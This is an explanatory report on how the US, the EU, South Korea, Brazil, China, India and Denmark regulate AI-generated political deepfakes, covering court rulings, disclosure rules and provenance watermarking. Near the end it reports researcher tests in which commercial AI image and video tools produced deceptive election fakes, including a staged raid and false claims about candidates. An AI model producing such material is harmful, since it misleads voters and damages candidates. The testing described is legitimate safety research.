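Laws that require a disclaimer make people say something rather than stop them from speaking. For commercial advertising, the Supreme Court set a looser test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require advertisers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and doesn't burden them too much. But campaign videos don't sell products, and courts apply a stricter test, exacting scrutiny, to the "paid for by" notices on political advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld such notices in 2010.

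### California and the label that filled the screen

California passed AB 2839 and AB 2655 in September 2024, weeks after Christopher Kohls posted his parody of Kamala Harris. AB 2839 applied to audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, if it was likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such material could sue a person who made or reposted it. Satire was legal if it carried a disclaimer.

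Kohls sued, and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, later joined him. The state defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). Judge John Mendez of that court suspended most of the law in October 2024.

Mendez gave his final ruling the following August, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He found that the law went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it covered videos that neither fooled nor harmed anyone. It also favoured one side of an argument, since it allowed deepfakes that made a candidate look heroic but could prohibit ones that made her look foolish.

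Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. But he found that the state hadn't shown that fact-checking, public education, narrower bans and existing laws would fail. The evidence on deepfakes is mixed, and because the state bears the burden of proof, any doubt counts against the law.

The law required the disclaimer "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. If a parody opened with "VOTE HARRIS" across the full width of the screen, a disclaimer in letters of that size would take seven lines, more than a widescreen picture can hold. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He also cited an earlier decision against San Francisco, which had required warnings covering 20% of certain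 advertisements. A label that fills the screen would therefore probably fail even the looser test for commercial advertising.

California suggested removing the size rule and keeping the disclaimer. Mendez refused because, without the rest of the law, satirists would have had to label their videos but people who made serious hoaxes would not.

His objection to a huge label is convincing, but a smaller one may not ruin satire. Kohls had called his video a parody in its title, and a notice on YouTube said that its sounds or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated. The video still attracted an enormous audience, although many of those viewers saw it in Elon Musk's post, which left out the title.

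Mendez also found the law too vague, because people couldn't tell in advance what it prohibited. His example was a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might put off some voters and attract others, so nobody can say whether it is "likely" to harm her chances. At the hearing, the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered the Harris parody.

The order stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. Another satirist could rely on the court's reasoning but might have to go to court first. No appeals court is known to have reviewed the decision.

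### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law made it a crime to distribute a deceptive, digitally made election message in reckless disregard of the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. The law applied from February until the general election in even-numbered years. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii blocked it three days before the 2026 period began, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

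The Babylon Bee was a plaintiff here too. The other plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, had about 7,500 Facebook followers and wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would keep quiet rather than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution. Park ruled that this self-censorship gave her the right to sue before anyone had charged her.

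The law covered far more than campaign advertising. The state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. It also covered media made with "digital technology" but didn't define the phrase, so a minor photo edit might have counted. A disclaimer made a video legal, but the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, be as large as the largest other text and, if the maker had altered existing material, direct viewers to the original.

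Unlike California's law, Hawaii's also covered deepfakes that helped a candidate. Park noted that this made little practical difference, because candidates don't sue over videos that improve their chances. Advocacy groups could sue as well, and needed to show only that voters were likely to be deceived.

Park's order is broader than Mendez's because it stops the officials in the case from enforcing the law against anyone. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) called the decision an important victory for satirical commentary.

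The Montana case shows how candidates can use such a law against their critics. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with AI-generated pictures attacking state legislators. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pins with their pronouns. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), from the committee's lawyers, says the pictures stood for bills the legislators had supported.

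Three candidates complained to Montana's commissioner of political practices, who opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. The commissioner changed his position the day before the August hearing, four months after the first complaint, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*.

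Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee anyway. She found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her order allowed Bartel and the committee to run the ads they had planned for the general election, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. The order doesn't protect other advertisers, and a final ruling could still differ.

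The gas pump is an easy case because nobody would think it dispenses money. The flags are harder because a legislator might well have held a pride flag at a rally, and a voter who sees a lifelike picture of it may believe that she did. The committee defended the picture as representing her voting record, which is much the same defence that sponsors of staged quotations use.

### Why Minnesota's ban still stands

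During certain periods before an election, Minnesota makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law can lose their nomination or office. Kohls also challenged this law, joined by Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video.

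In February 2026, a federal appeals court rejected Kohls and Franson's request to suspend the law. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Steven Colloton (2026) wrote that Kohls had no standing because he hadn't shown that the law threatened him personally. The law covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe, and Kohls had labelled his as parody. Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought it realistic.

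Franson lost for a different reason. She had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction, a court order stopping the state from enforcing the law. She had also voted for the law. Courts grant early injunctions to prevent urgent harm, and such a long delay suggests that the harm isn't urgent. The appeals court left the trial court to decide whether the law was constitutional.

Delay also hurt Musk's company xAI when it challenged Minnesota's separate ban on AI "nudification" tools. The state enacted the ban in May 2026, and xAI sued five days before it took effect. The judge wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

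Colloton's opinion helps satirists in one way, because it treats a video labelled as parody as legal under Minnesota's election law. A notice that says only "AI-generated" might not be enough. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that his label was in the video's title, not in the video itself. In March 2026, they asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which is the latest step listed in the institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

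They have a point, because the label disappeared when Musk reposted the video, so the same video was lawful on Kohls's channel but possibly criminal on Franson's account. That is awkward for Kohls, who wants others to share his work, but it also supports the state's argument that some viewers will mistake an unlabelled parody for a real video.

### Platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. States can't override that protection, because federal law takes priority over conflicting state laws.

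AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez struck it down from the bench because federal law overrode it, ruling that "the entire statute is preempted" (Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025)). He didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment, and Legal Newsline reported that the ruling applied to only two platforms.

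Musk's company X also invoked Section 230 against Minnesota's ban, without success. In July 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls's appeal was pending but let the Section 230 claim proceed, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) describes. In December she ruled that X lacked standing for that claim too, because Minnesota's ban punishes only people who mean to injure a candidate or influence an election result, and X hadn't shown that it ever shared deepfakes for either purpose. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X was "agnostic about a user's motivation".

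The two outcomes suggest that a state's law is more likely to survive in court if it regulates people who share deepfakes on purpose than if it orders platforms to remove them. But Provinzino didn't reject X's reading of Section 230, so a platform that was prosecuted could raise it again. FindLaw reports that X also lost a Fourteenth Amendment claim, but that the dispute over the law continues.

Section 230 doesn't protect the person who makes a deepfake. It may not protect a company whose AI model generates one either, because the immunity covers only information that someone else provides. None of these election cases tested that question.

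### Are existing laws and public replies enough?

Supporters of deepfake laws argue that voters need to know which words and actions are real, and that a hoax released just before the vote can do damage before anyone corrects it. The video falsely announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from the Irish presidential race is an example. But a state can ban that kind of video without a general deepfake law. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal, or about when, where and how to vote. That law wouldn't cover a fake video of a candidate confessing to taking a bribe, which could be just as damaging on the last weekend before the vote.

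The judges preferred to have most other falsehoods answered with true speech, known as counterspeech. Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for counterspeech and stay in people's minds. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written lies do the same. Barari and colleagues' comparison of video with text supports the plaintiffs' expert, but it doesn't show that corrections work. Clark and Lewandowsky found that even a specific warning didn't fully cancel a deepfake's effect.

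Mendez thought crowdsourced fact-checks such as X's Community Notes could work on a large scale. These may help, but voters can see a video before anyone adds a note, or see it somewhere else. Park also suggested teaching the public to recognise false political content. Both sides' experts agreed that this would help, and she rejected Hawaii's objection that it would cost more than a ban. Research on such lessons is promising, but mostly for still images. The judges' alternatives are clearly less restrictive than a ban, but it is far less certain that they would protect voters as well as a ban would.

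Defamation law is another option. Politicians who sue have to meet the same test of knowledge or recklessness as Falwell. Someone who makes a deepfake usually knows that the event never happened, so proving knowledge may be easier than in an ordinary case. Determining what viewers would take as fact is harder. If a deepfake stages a politician's real words, the politician would have to show that the invented tone or setting did harm that the words hadn't already done.

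Time is a bigger problem, because a defamation case can take years and American judges rarely order a publisher to remove something before trial. Any damages arrive long after the election, though the threat of them may still deter a party committee with money and a reputation to lose. Special deepfake laws don't necessarily work faster, as Oregon's slow investigation of Jonathan Lockwood's videos shows.

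Opponents also warn that politicians will use these laws against their critics. The Montana complaints are the best evidence for this, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had publicly singled out Kohls's parody as illegal under a new law. Supporters can point out that Montana's commissioner eventually backed down, but by then the committee had spent months under investigation and had needed lawyers to fight it. Requiring officials to quickly dismiss complaints about obvious jokes would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to decide which jokes qualify.

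California argued that its law wasn't vague because it covered only fakes that looked authentic. This limit is reasonable, and many other laws rely on what a "reasonable person" would think, but it doesn't separate hoaxes from satire because people also mistake satire for news. Fact-checkers have examined Babylon Bee stories as if they were serious claims. Lawmakers could more easily fix the other vague part, the prediction that a video is "likely" to hurt a candidate, by requiring proof that it did.

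### What would a law need in order to survive?

Mendez suggested several narrower laws that might survive in court. A state could ban demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them. It could also let only candidates sue, and only over unprotected false speech that had actually harmed them. Laws like these would cover a fake message that sends voters to the wrong polling place, but not the video of James Talarico rewriting Genesis, unless he could prove something close to defamation.

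Lawmakers who want to go further than defamation law face a dilemma. If they ban only deepfakes that harm candidates, as California did, a judge may find that the law favours one viewpoint. If they also ban flattering deepfakes, as Hawaii did, the law restricts more speech and is easier to attack as too broad. Defamation law avoids this problem because courts have long treated defamation as unprotected speech, which is one reason for lawmakers to stay close to it.

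The rulings also suggest practical lessons for legislators. Exemptions for broadcasters or candidates make a law harder to defend, because judges treat them as discrimination between speakers. Legislators should try other measures before passing a ban, or at least collect evidence that these wouldn't work. Mendez found no sign that California had explored alternatives, and Hawaii's legislative record didn't mention any. A law should also exempt evident satire without requiring a label, and leave the removal of users' posts to the platforms.

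Even a carefully written law would face uncertainty. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on a political deepfake law, and the only federal appeals court decision among these cases avoided the constitutional question. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so their federal trial judges follow the same appeals court. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow that court's precedents and could take a more favourable view of similar laws.

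The plaintiffs have also mostly been satirists, or critics with an obvious point to make. A sponsor who passed off a realistic fake as secret footage would be a much less sympathetic plaintiff, and probably could not argue that a label undermined the satire.

The largest open question is whether courts will uphold laws that only require a disclaimer, which are far more common than bans. Mendez and Park both relied on a Ninth Circuit precedent that applies strict scrutiny when a state compels people to include a message in non-commercial speech, so even a small AI notice could be struck down. But a short, readable notice on a super PAC's paid advertisement closely resembles the "paid for by" line that courts already accept. Mendez rejected that comparison for satirists, but neither he nor Park had to decide whether it holds for a paid, serious advertisement. Oregon is also in the Ninth Circuit,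 so a fine under its disclosure law could lead to a test case.

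## How do other countries regulate AI-generated campaign video?

The European Union requires a notice on deepfakes, while South Korea bans realistic ones in the 90 days before an election, even with a notice. China and India require labels on AI-generated material, whether or not it is political. Denmark's government has proposed giving people a legal right over realistic imitations of their face and voice. The First Amendment doesn't limit these governments, but they still have to decide how to treat satire.

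### Two duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that supply AI tools and the people who publish what the tools make. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, a supplier (a "provider") must put a machine-readable mark in everything its system generates, and anyone who uses the system professionally (a "deployer") must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. If a political party publishes a deepfake made with Google's video model, Google is the provider and the party is the deployer.

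The party can't rely on Google's hidden mark because, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, no later than their first exposure to the deepfake. Ken Paxton's notice, which appeared about 20 seconds into the Genesis video, would probably have come too late, and so would the disclosures at the end of many of Bruce Blakeman's videos.

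The EU's lighter disclosure duty for evident satire does not require the screen-filling label that Judge Mendez objected to in California. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the notice must still meet the ordinary requirements of clarity and timing, so a satirist can use a discreet notice but can't delay it until after the joke.

Physically impossible scenes that could not mislead anyone need no notice. The Oregon video of a politician with claws might qualify, but a video of Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon would not.

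The European definition is broader than most American ones in that it covers people who don't exist but plausibly could. A party would therefore have to label realistic videos like the one Fidesz posted of an invented soldier's execution, or the Bangladeshi street interviews with invented voters.

The largest gap is the exemption for personal use. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media has no duty under the act, however many people see it. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity. Charles Curran, whom X pays for the attention his posts attract, would probably have to disclose his use of AI if he worked in Europe. The provider's duty doesn't depend on who uses the tool, so even an exempt video should contain a hidden mark.

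Parties can't use this exemption by hiring freelancers, because an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

### Which European duties apply now?

Article 50's marking and labeling duties both now apply. They took effect on August 2, 2026, but a law amending the AI Act that summer gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Deployers got no extra time, although they don't have to label material generated before August 2. The law's other delays mainly concern high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

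Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Commission and a board of national representatives have judged the code adequate, so companies and parties that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show this in their own way and may face more requests for information.

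The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). A familiar icon would be easier to recognise than many differently worded notices. But Wittenberg and colleagues' results suggest that it would reduce viewers' belief in a video less than a warning that the video had been manipulated.

National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These fines are a much stronger deterrent than Oregon's maximum of $10,000, at least for sponsors the authorities can find. They would probably have done little to deter whoever posted the fake video in Ireland of Catherine Connolly withdrawing her candidacy.

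A notice doesn't make an unlawful video lawful, so a politician can still rely on defamation, privacy or data protection law against a correctly labelled deepfake. Under the guidelines, calling a video satire does not excuse ignoring those rights.

### Why big platforms stopped selling political advertisements in the EU

A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, covers political advertising whether or not it uses AI. Most of its rules have applied since October 10, 2025. Advertisements must be labeled as political and give viewers access to information about who paid, how much, and which election they concern. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU can't buy advertisements about it.

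Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the rules, and Meta did the same in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were too hard to apply. Meta's decision also covered advertisements about social issues, so charities and campaign groups lost a way to reach people.

This makes it much harder to copy the American method of paying to show chosen voters an AI-generated attack. But politicians and parties can still post videos for free. The Budapest branch of Fidesz released its execution video in February 2026, four months after the sales stopped. The change favours politicians who already have large followings, because a little-known candidate can no longer buy an audience on Facebook or YouTube. Voters also lose the sponsorship details that the regulation was supposed to give them, since an ordinary post doesn't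 carry the same information as an advertisement.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korean politicians used AI campaign video before they banned it. During the 2022 presidential election, an avatar called "AI Yoon Suk Yeol" gave cheeky answers to voters' questions on behalf of the real candidate, who won. A few months later, some candidates in local elections used an avatar of Yoon to make it look as if he had endorsed them. The National Election Commission could do little because the law provided no punishment.

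Lawmakers first leaned towards allowing such material with a label. They changed their minds in late 2023 after one of them, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The ban's length came from an existing rule that stops lawmakers publishing reports on their own work in the 90 days before a general election.

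South Korea has one of the strictest laws. For 90 days before a vote, nobody may make, edit, share or post AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning if it is "difficult to distinguish from reality". The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $35,000). Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it clearly.

While in force, the ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown agreed, or the video has a label. The digital rights group Open Net Korea challenged the ban in a constitutional complaint in October 2025. The group argues in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) that the ban covers satire, faithful reconstructions of real events that nobody filmed, and anonymous voters who campaign through an invented persona. The ban also covers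 a candidate's AI-generated presentation of their own promises.

These objections are strong, but the law avoids some of the problems that American judges raised. Officials only have to decide whether a video looks real and whether someone made or shared it for campaigning. They don't have to predict whether it will hurt a candidate or decide whether a joke is obvious enough to count as satire. Open Net Korea's claim that the ban has no precedent anywhere may have been fair when lawmakers passed the ban in December 2023, but Brazil adopted a similar rule two months later.

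South Korea's ban also applies to ordinary voters. In April 2025, when many Koreans were using AI to turn their photographs into cartoons, the election commission warned that posting an AI-made voice or image to support a candidate could be a crime, according to 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. A cartoon would probably not break the law, because nobody would mistake it for reality, but a lifelike picture of a candidate comforting a pensioner would.

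### How South Korea has enforced the ban

Most enforcement in South Korea consists of requests to delete posts. The election commission made 388 such requests over deepfakes in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. In 2026 it had made 10,319 by May 27, a week before the local elections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

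The 27-fold rise between the first two elections is not a reliable measure of how much more common deepfakes became. The law was new in 2024, and officials find more when they search harder. The figures also count posts, so one popular video may be counted many times.

Very few of these posts led to criminal cases. By May 20, 2026, when requests had reached 8,832, the commission had made two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings. The day after the vote, police announced that they had apprehended 4,191 people for alleged election offences. Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* reported that 51 of them, about 1.2%, were in deepfake cases. In Seoul, 8 of the 304 election cases under investigation two days before the vote involved AI, and Jung reported for The Herald Business that the surge authorities feared had not appeared.

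The ban may have deterred people, or officials may have expected too much trouble. The figures don't show which, because nobody knows how many deepfakes campaigners would have made without the ban.

The commission filed its first complaints under the ban days before the 2025 presidential election. The complaints were against three people, including YouTubers, over deepfakes showing, for example, candidates in prison uniforms (Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*).

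In early 2026, a man who hoped to lead a district of Ulsan, South Korea, posted a fake news report in which an AI-generated presenter said *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. A court convicted him and fined him 2 million won, about $1,400, as 이 (2026) reported that December in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*. A fine that size can also bar a Korean politician from standing for office for five years.

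The commission had filed its complaint 114 days before the vote, when the ban had not yet begun. The man was convicted under a different provision, which increases the punishment for spreading false information about an election if the offender uses a deepfake. This supports Open Net Korea's argument that a law against falsehoods can deal with harmful deepfakes without a ban on all realistic ones, although this case involved a false *Time* cover, which is much easier to disprove than a staged quotation.

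The banned material can be trivial. In another case, in May 2026, thousands of people viewed an AI-generated picture of a man from behind, wearing a political party's jacket and carrying shopping through a market. He looked like Cho Kuk, a parliamentary candidate, whose campaign denied making the picture. An election official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why the commission interferes with posts made "simply out of fan support".

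The commission increasingly relies on a detection program called Aegis because its staff can't reliably recognise fakes by eye. Aegis can't access much of what people share in private group chats, and its false alarms could lead officials to demand the removal of lawful posts.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's rules come from its Superior Electoral Court, which both runs elections and decides disputes about them. The court adopted Resolution 23.732 in February 2024, ahead of that year's municipal elections. The resolution allowed AI in campaign material with a clear notice but banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy. The ban applied even if the person shown had agreed, and it also covered deepfakes of dead or fictional people.

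Indonesia's Golkar party could not have used its video of the dead dictator Suharto under this rule, with or without his family's permission. An AI-dubbed speech would also be risky, even if the candidate had authorised it, because dubbing changes the candidate's voice.

A candidate who broke the ban could lose their candidacy or, if already elected, their office. These penalties are a stronger deterrent than a fine, but they also give opponents a reason to complain about minor violations, since a successful complaint could overturn the election result. They are less of a threat to anonymous supporters, who have no office to lose, so the resolution also made platforms liable if they failed to remove certain unlawful content immediately during the election period.

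### Labels on everything in China and India

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, make AI companies, users and platforms all responsible for labelling AI-generated video. The company that generates a video must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, if the video could confuse the public, a visible one. Users must declare that a video is AI-generated when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice.

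If a video's metadata contains no label, the platform must mark it as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, or as suspected if the platform itself finds signs of AI. Because detectors are often wrong, a "suspected" notice is more honest than a confident one, but an official could also use it to cast doubt on genuine footage.

China's labeling rules have no exemption for satire. Other Chinese laws matter far more to anyone who mocks a leader, because they let the authorities remove the video and punish its maker even if it is correctly labeled. China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so its rules provide little evidence about how labels affect a campaign.

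India's rules apply in contested elections. Since February 20, 2026, they have required AI tools and platforms to prominently label synthetic audio and video that looks or sounds real. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

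The Indian rules don't mention satire either, but they may not apply to an obvious cartoon because they cover only material that people are likely to take for a real person or event. The Modi dream video would be a difficult case because it put a real person's likeness in an imaginary scene.

In October 2025, shortly before the Bihar state election, India's Election Commission told parties and candidates to put a label over at least 10% of the visible area of AI-generated campaign videos and to name whoever was responsible for them. On a phone screen 15 centimetres high, the label would be a full-width strip 1.5 centimetres high, which viewers would be much more likely to notice than the faint corner notices on American advertisements.

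### A right to your own face in Denmark

The Danish government's 2025 proposal would change copyright law to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Someone whose likeness was misused could demand removal and seek compensation without having to prove that anyone was deceived.

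The proposal exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. A deepfake of a prime minister promising to replace teachers with slot machines would probably be exempt, but one that gave the wrong polling day would not be, even if its maker called it a joke.

Staged quotations, in which a realistic imitation of a politician reads the politician's own words, would be harder to judge. Such a video may contain no humour, but its sponsor could still call it criticism of someone in power. A court's interpretation of that phrase would determine whether the right protected politicians from misleading videos or from embarrassing ones.

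A right of this kind would not help the Muslims whom the BJP's Assam video portrayed as a threat, because the video did not imitate any particular person.

### The rules compared

| | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Satire | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI companies and professional users | Generating content, for companies; publishing a deepfake, for users | Lighter notice if evident | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
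| South Korea | Everyone | Realistic AI material used for campaigning in the last 90 days | No exemption | Up to seven years in prison, or 10–50 million won |
| Brazil (2024 rules) | Campaigns and platforms | A deepfake that helps or harms a candidacy | No special exemption | Loss of candidacy or office |
| China | AI companies, platforms and users | AI-generated content | No exemption | Set by other laws |
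| India | AI tools and platforms; users of large platforms | Synthetic material that seems real | No exemption | Loss of a platform's legal protection |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | Anyone who publishes an imitation | A realistic imitation without consent | Exempt, unless it is dangerous misinformation | Removal and compensation |

The slot machine parody would probably be legal in Oregon and New York but could be a crime in South Korea. It appears 45 days before the vote, well inside the period covered by South Korea's ban, and its "AI-generated" label is no defence. If a party published it in the EU, the small grey label might be enough for evident satire, provided viewers could read it from the start. Brazil's 2024 rule would probably have prohibited the video because it uses a lifelike depiction of a candidate to damage that candidate's chances.

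### Who decides what comes down?

The most serious objection to strict rules is that officials can use them to remove criticism of the government. India's February 2026 rules cut the time a platform has to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that such a short deadline would lead to automatic censorship.

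The warning is plausible because a platform has little to gain by resisting. If it leaves a lawful parody online while it checks the order, it risks losing its legal protection. If it removes the parody by mistake, it usually faces no penalty, and the satirist has to fight to get the video restored. Few lawyers could assess a disputed parody in three hours, let alone bring the case before a judge.

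The risk of abuse is greatest when a government orders the removal of a video that targets it. In India, a court ordered the removal of the Congress party's video about Modi's mother, so a judge at least had a chance to consider the case. In South Korea, an election commission handles removals instead of the ruling party, but it made thousands of deletion requests for each criminal complaint it filed, so courts reviewed few of its decisions.

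Platforms don't always remove illegal posts when officials ask. In the elections of 2022 to 2025, South Korean officials detected 251,379 posts that broke election law, including violations that didn't involve deepfakes. More than 11,000 were still online despite deletion requests, and foreign platforms such as Facebook and YouTube were particularly slow to act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*. Foreign companies' reluctance to delete posts may protect Korean satirists, but it also keeps hoaxes online.

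Court orders can also take too long to stop a last-minute hoax like the one about Connolly. The order against the video of Modi's mother took about a week. A law could leave disputes about satire to a judge but require removal within hours for false claims about who is standing or when to vote, which officials can check against public records.

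## What do platforms and makers of video models do about it?

Companies can act when someone generates a video, uploads it, pays to promote it or complains about it. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X now label some AI-generated video automatically. But in a 2026 audit, only a third of the deepfakes that researchers found by searching for sensitive subjects had a label.

### Rules on generating politicians

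A company that runs a video model on its own computers can refuse a request, check the video before delivering it, or close a user's account. Companies use these powers very differently when the request involves a politician, and they often change their rules.

In October 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians and other public figures at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), xAI's Grok allowed all 15, and Meta's tool declined only the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half. OpenAI's video app, Sora, showed real people only if they had opted in, while public figures had to fill in a form to opt out of ChatGPT's images. OpenAI said the rules differed because hyperrealistic video raised important concerns about likeness and deception. A year earlier, neither Google nor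 OpenAI had allowed AI-generated images of public figures.

Sora was the strictest tool in the Tow Center's test, but its rules still had gaps. OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The company then decided to close Sora for business reasons, as it used a lot of scarce computing power (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)).

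Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked popular AI tools to make deceptive election material. Every tool produced some convincing fakes, such as a made-up police-style raid on a voter registration drive, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had switched from realistic scenes to cartoons, but Meta's tool produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements.

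Later that month, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported a much worse result for OpenAI, whose new image generator made images that spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests (NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026)). The two results may both be right, because the Brennan Center mostly asked for false scenes and documents about voting, and safeguards against those don't necessarily block false claims about candidates. OpenAI may also have changed the generator between the tests.

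Freely downloadable models are much harder to control. Their developers can attach licence terms, but they can't see what someone makes on a private computer, refuse a request or recall the copies. In the DF26 test, volunteers couldn't distinguish real footage from clips made with one such model, LTX 2.3. Restrictions on commercial tools still stop casual users and may deter campaigns that publish under their own names, but they do much less to stop a determined hoaxer.

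### How provenance data works

Provenance data is machine-readable information, in metadata or a watermark, that records how a file was made. The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

When a video model finishes a clip, the software writes a short record of which company's tool generated it, such as OpenAI's. It then calculates a hash, a short code based on the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has since altered a single frame, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

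A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the content is true or fair. Metadata is also easy to lose, because it is separate from the picture and a platform may drop it when processing an upload. The Washington Post posted a Sora clip with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. None kept the metadata, and only YouTube gave any sign of the clip's origin, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

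A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID, for instance, makes changes that people can't see but the right software can detect. In a simplified version, a secret key labels each of 10,000 spots in a frame "slightly lighter" or "slightly darker". In an ordinary video, about 5,000 spots will match the key by chance, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 150. If the generator adjusts the picture so that 5,500 spots match, chance can't plausibly explain the result.

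Compression may undo some of these changes, but the pattern can survive. Even 5,250 matches would be five standard deviations above the average, a result expected by chance in about one in 3.5 million unmarked frames. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to the four platforms and downloaded them in September 2026. Most of the original provenance data was gone, except for the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read.

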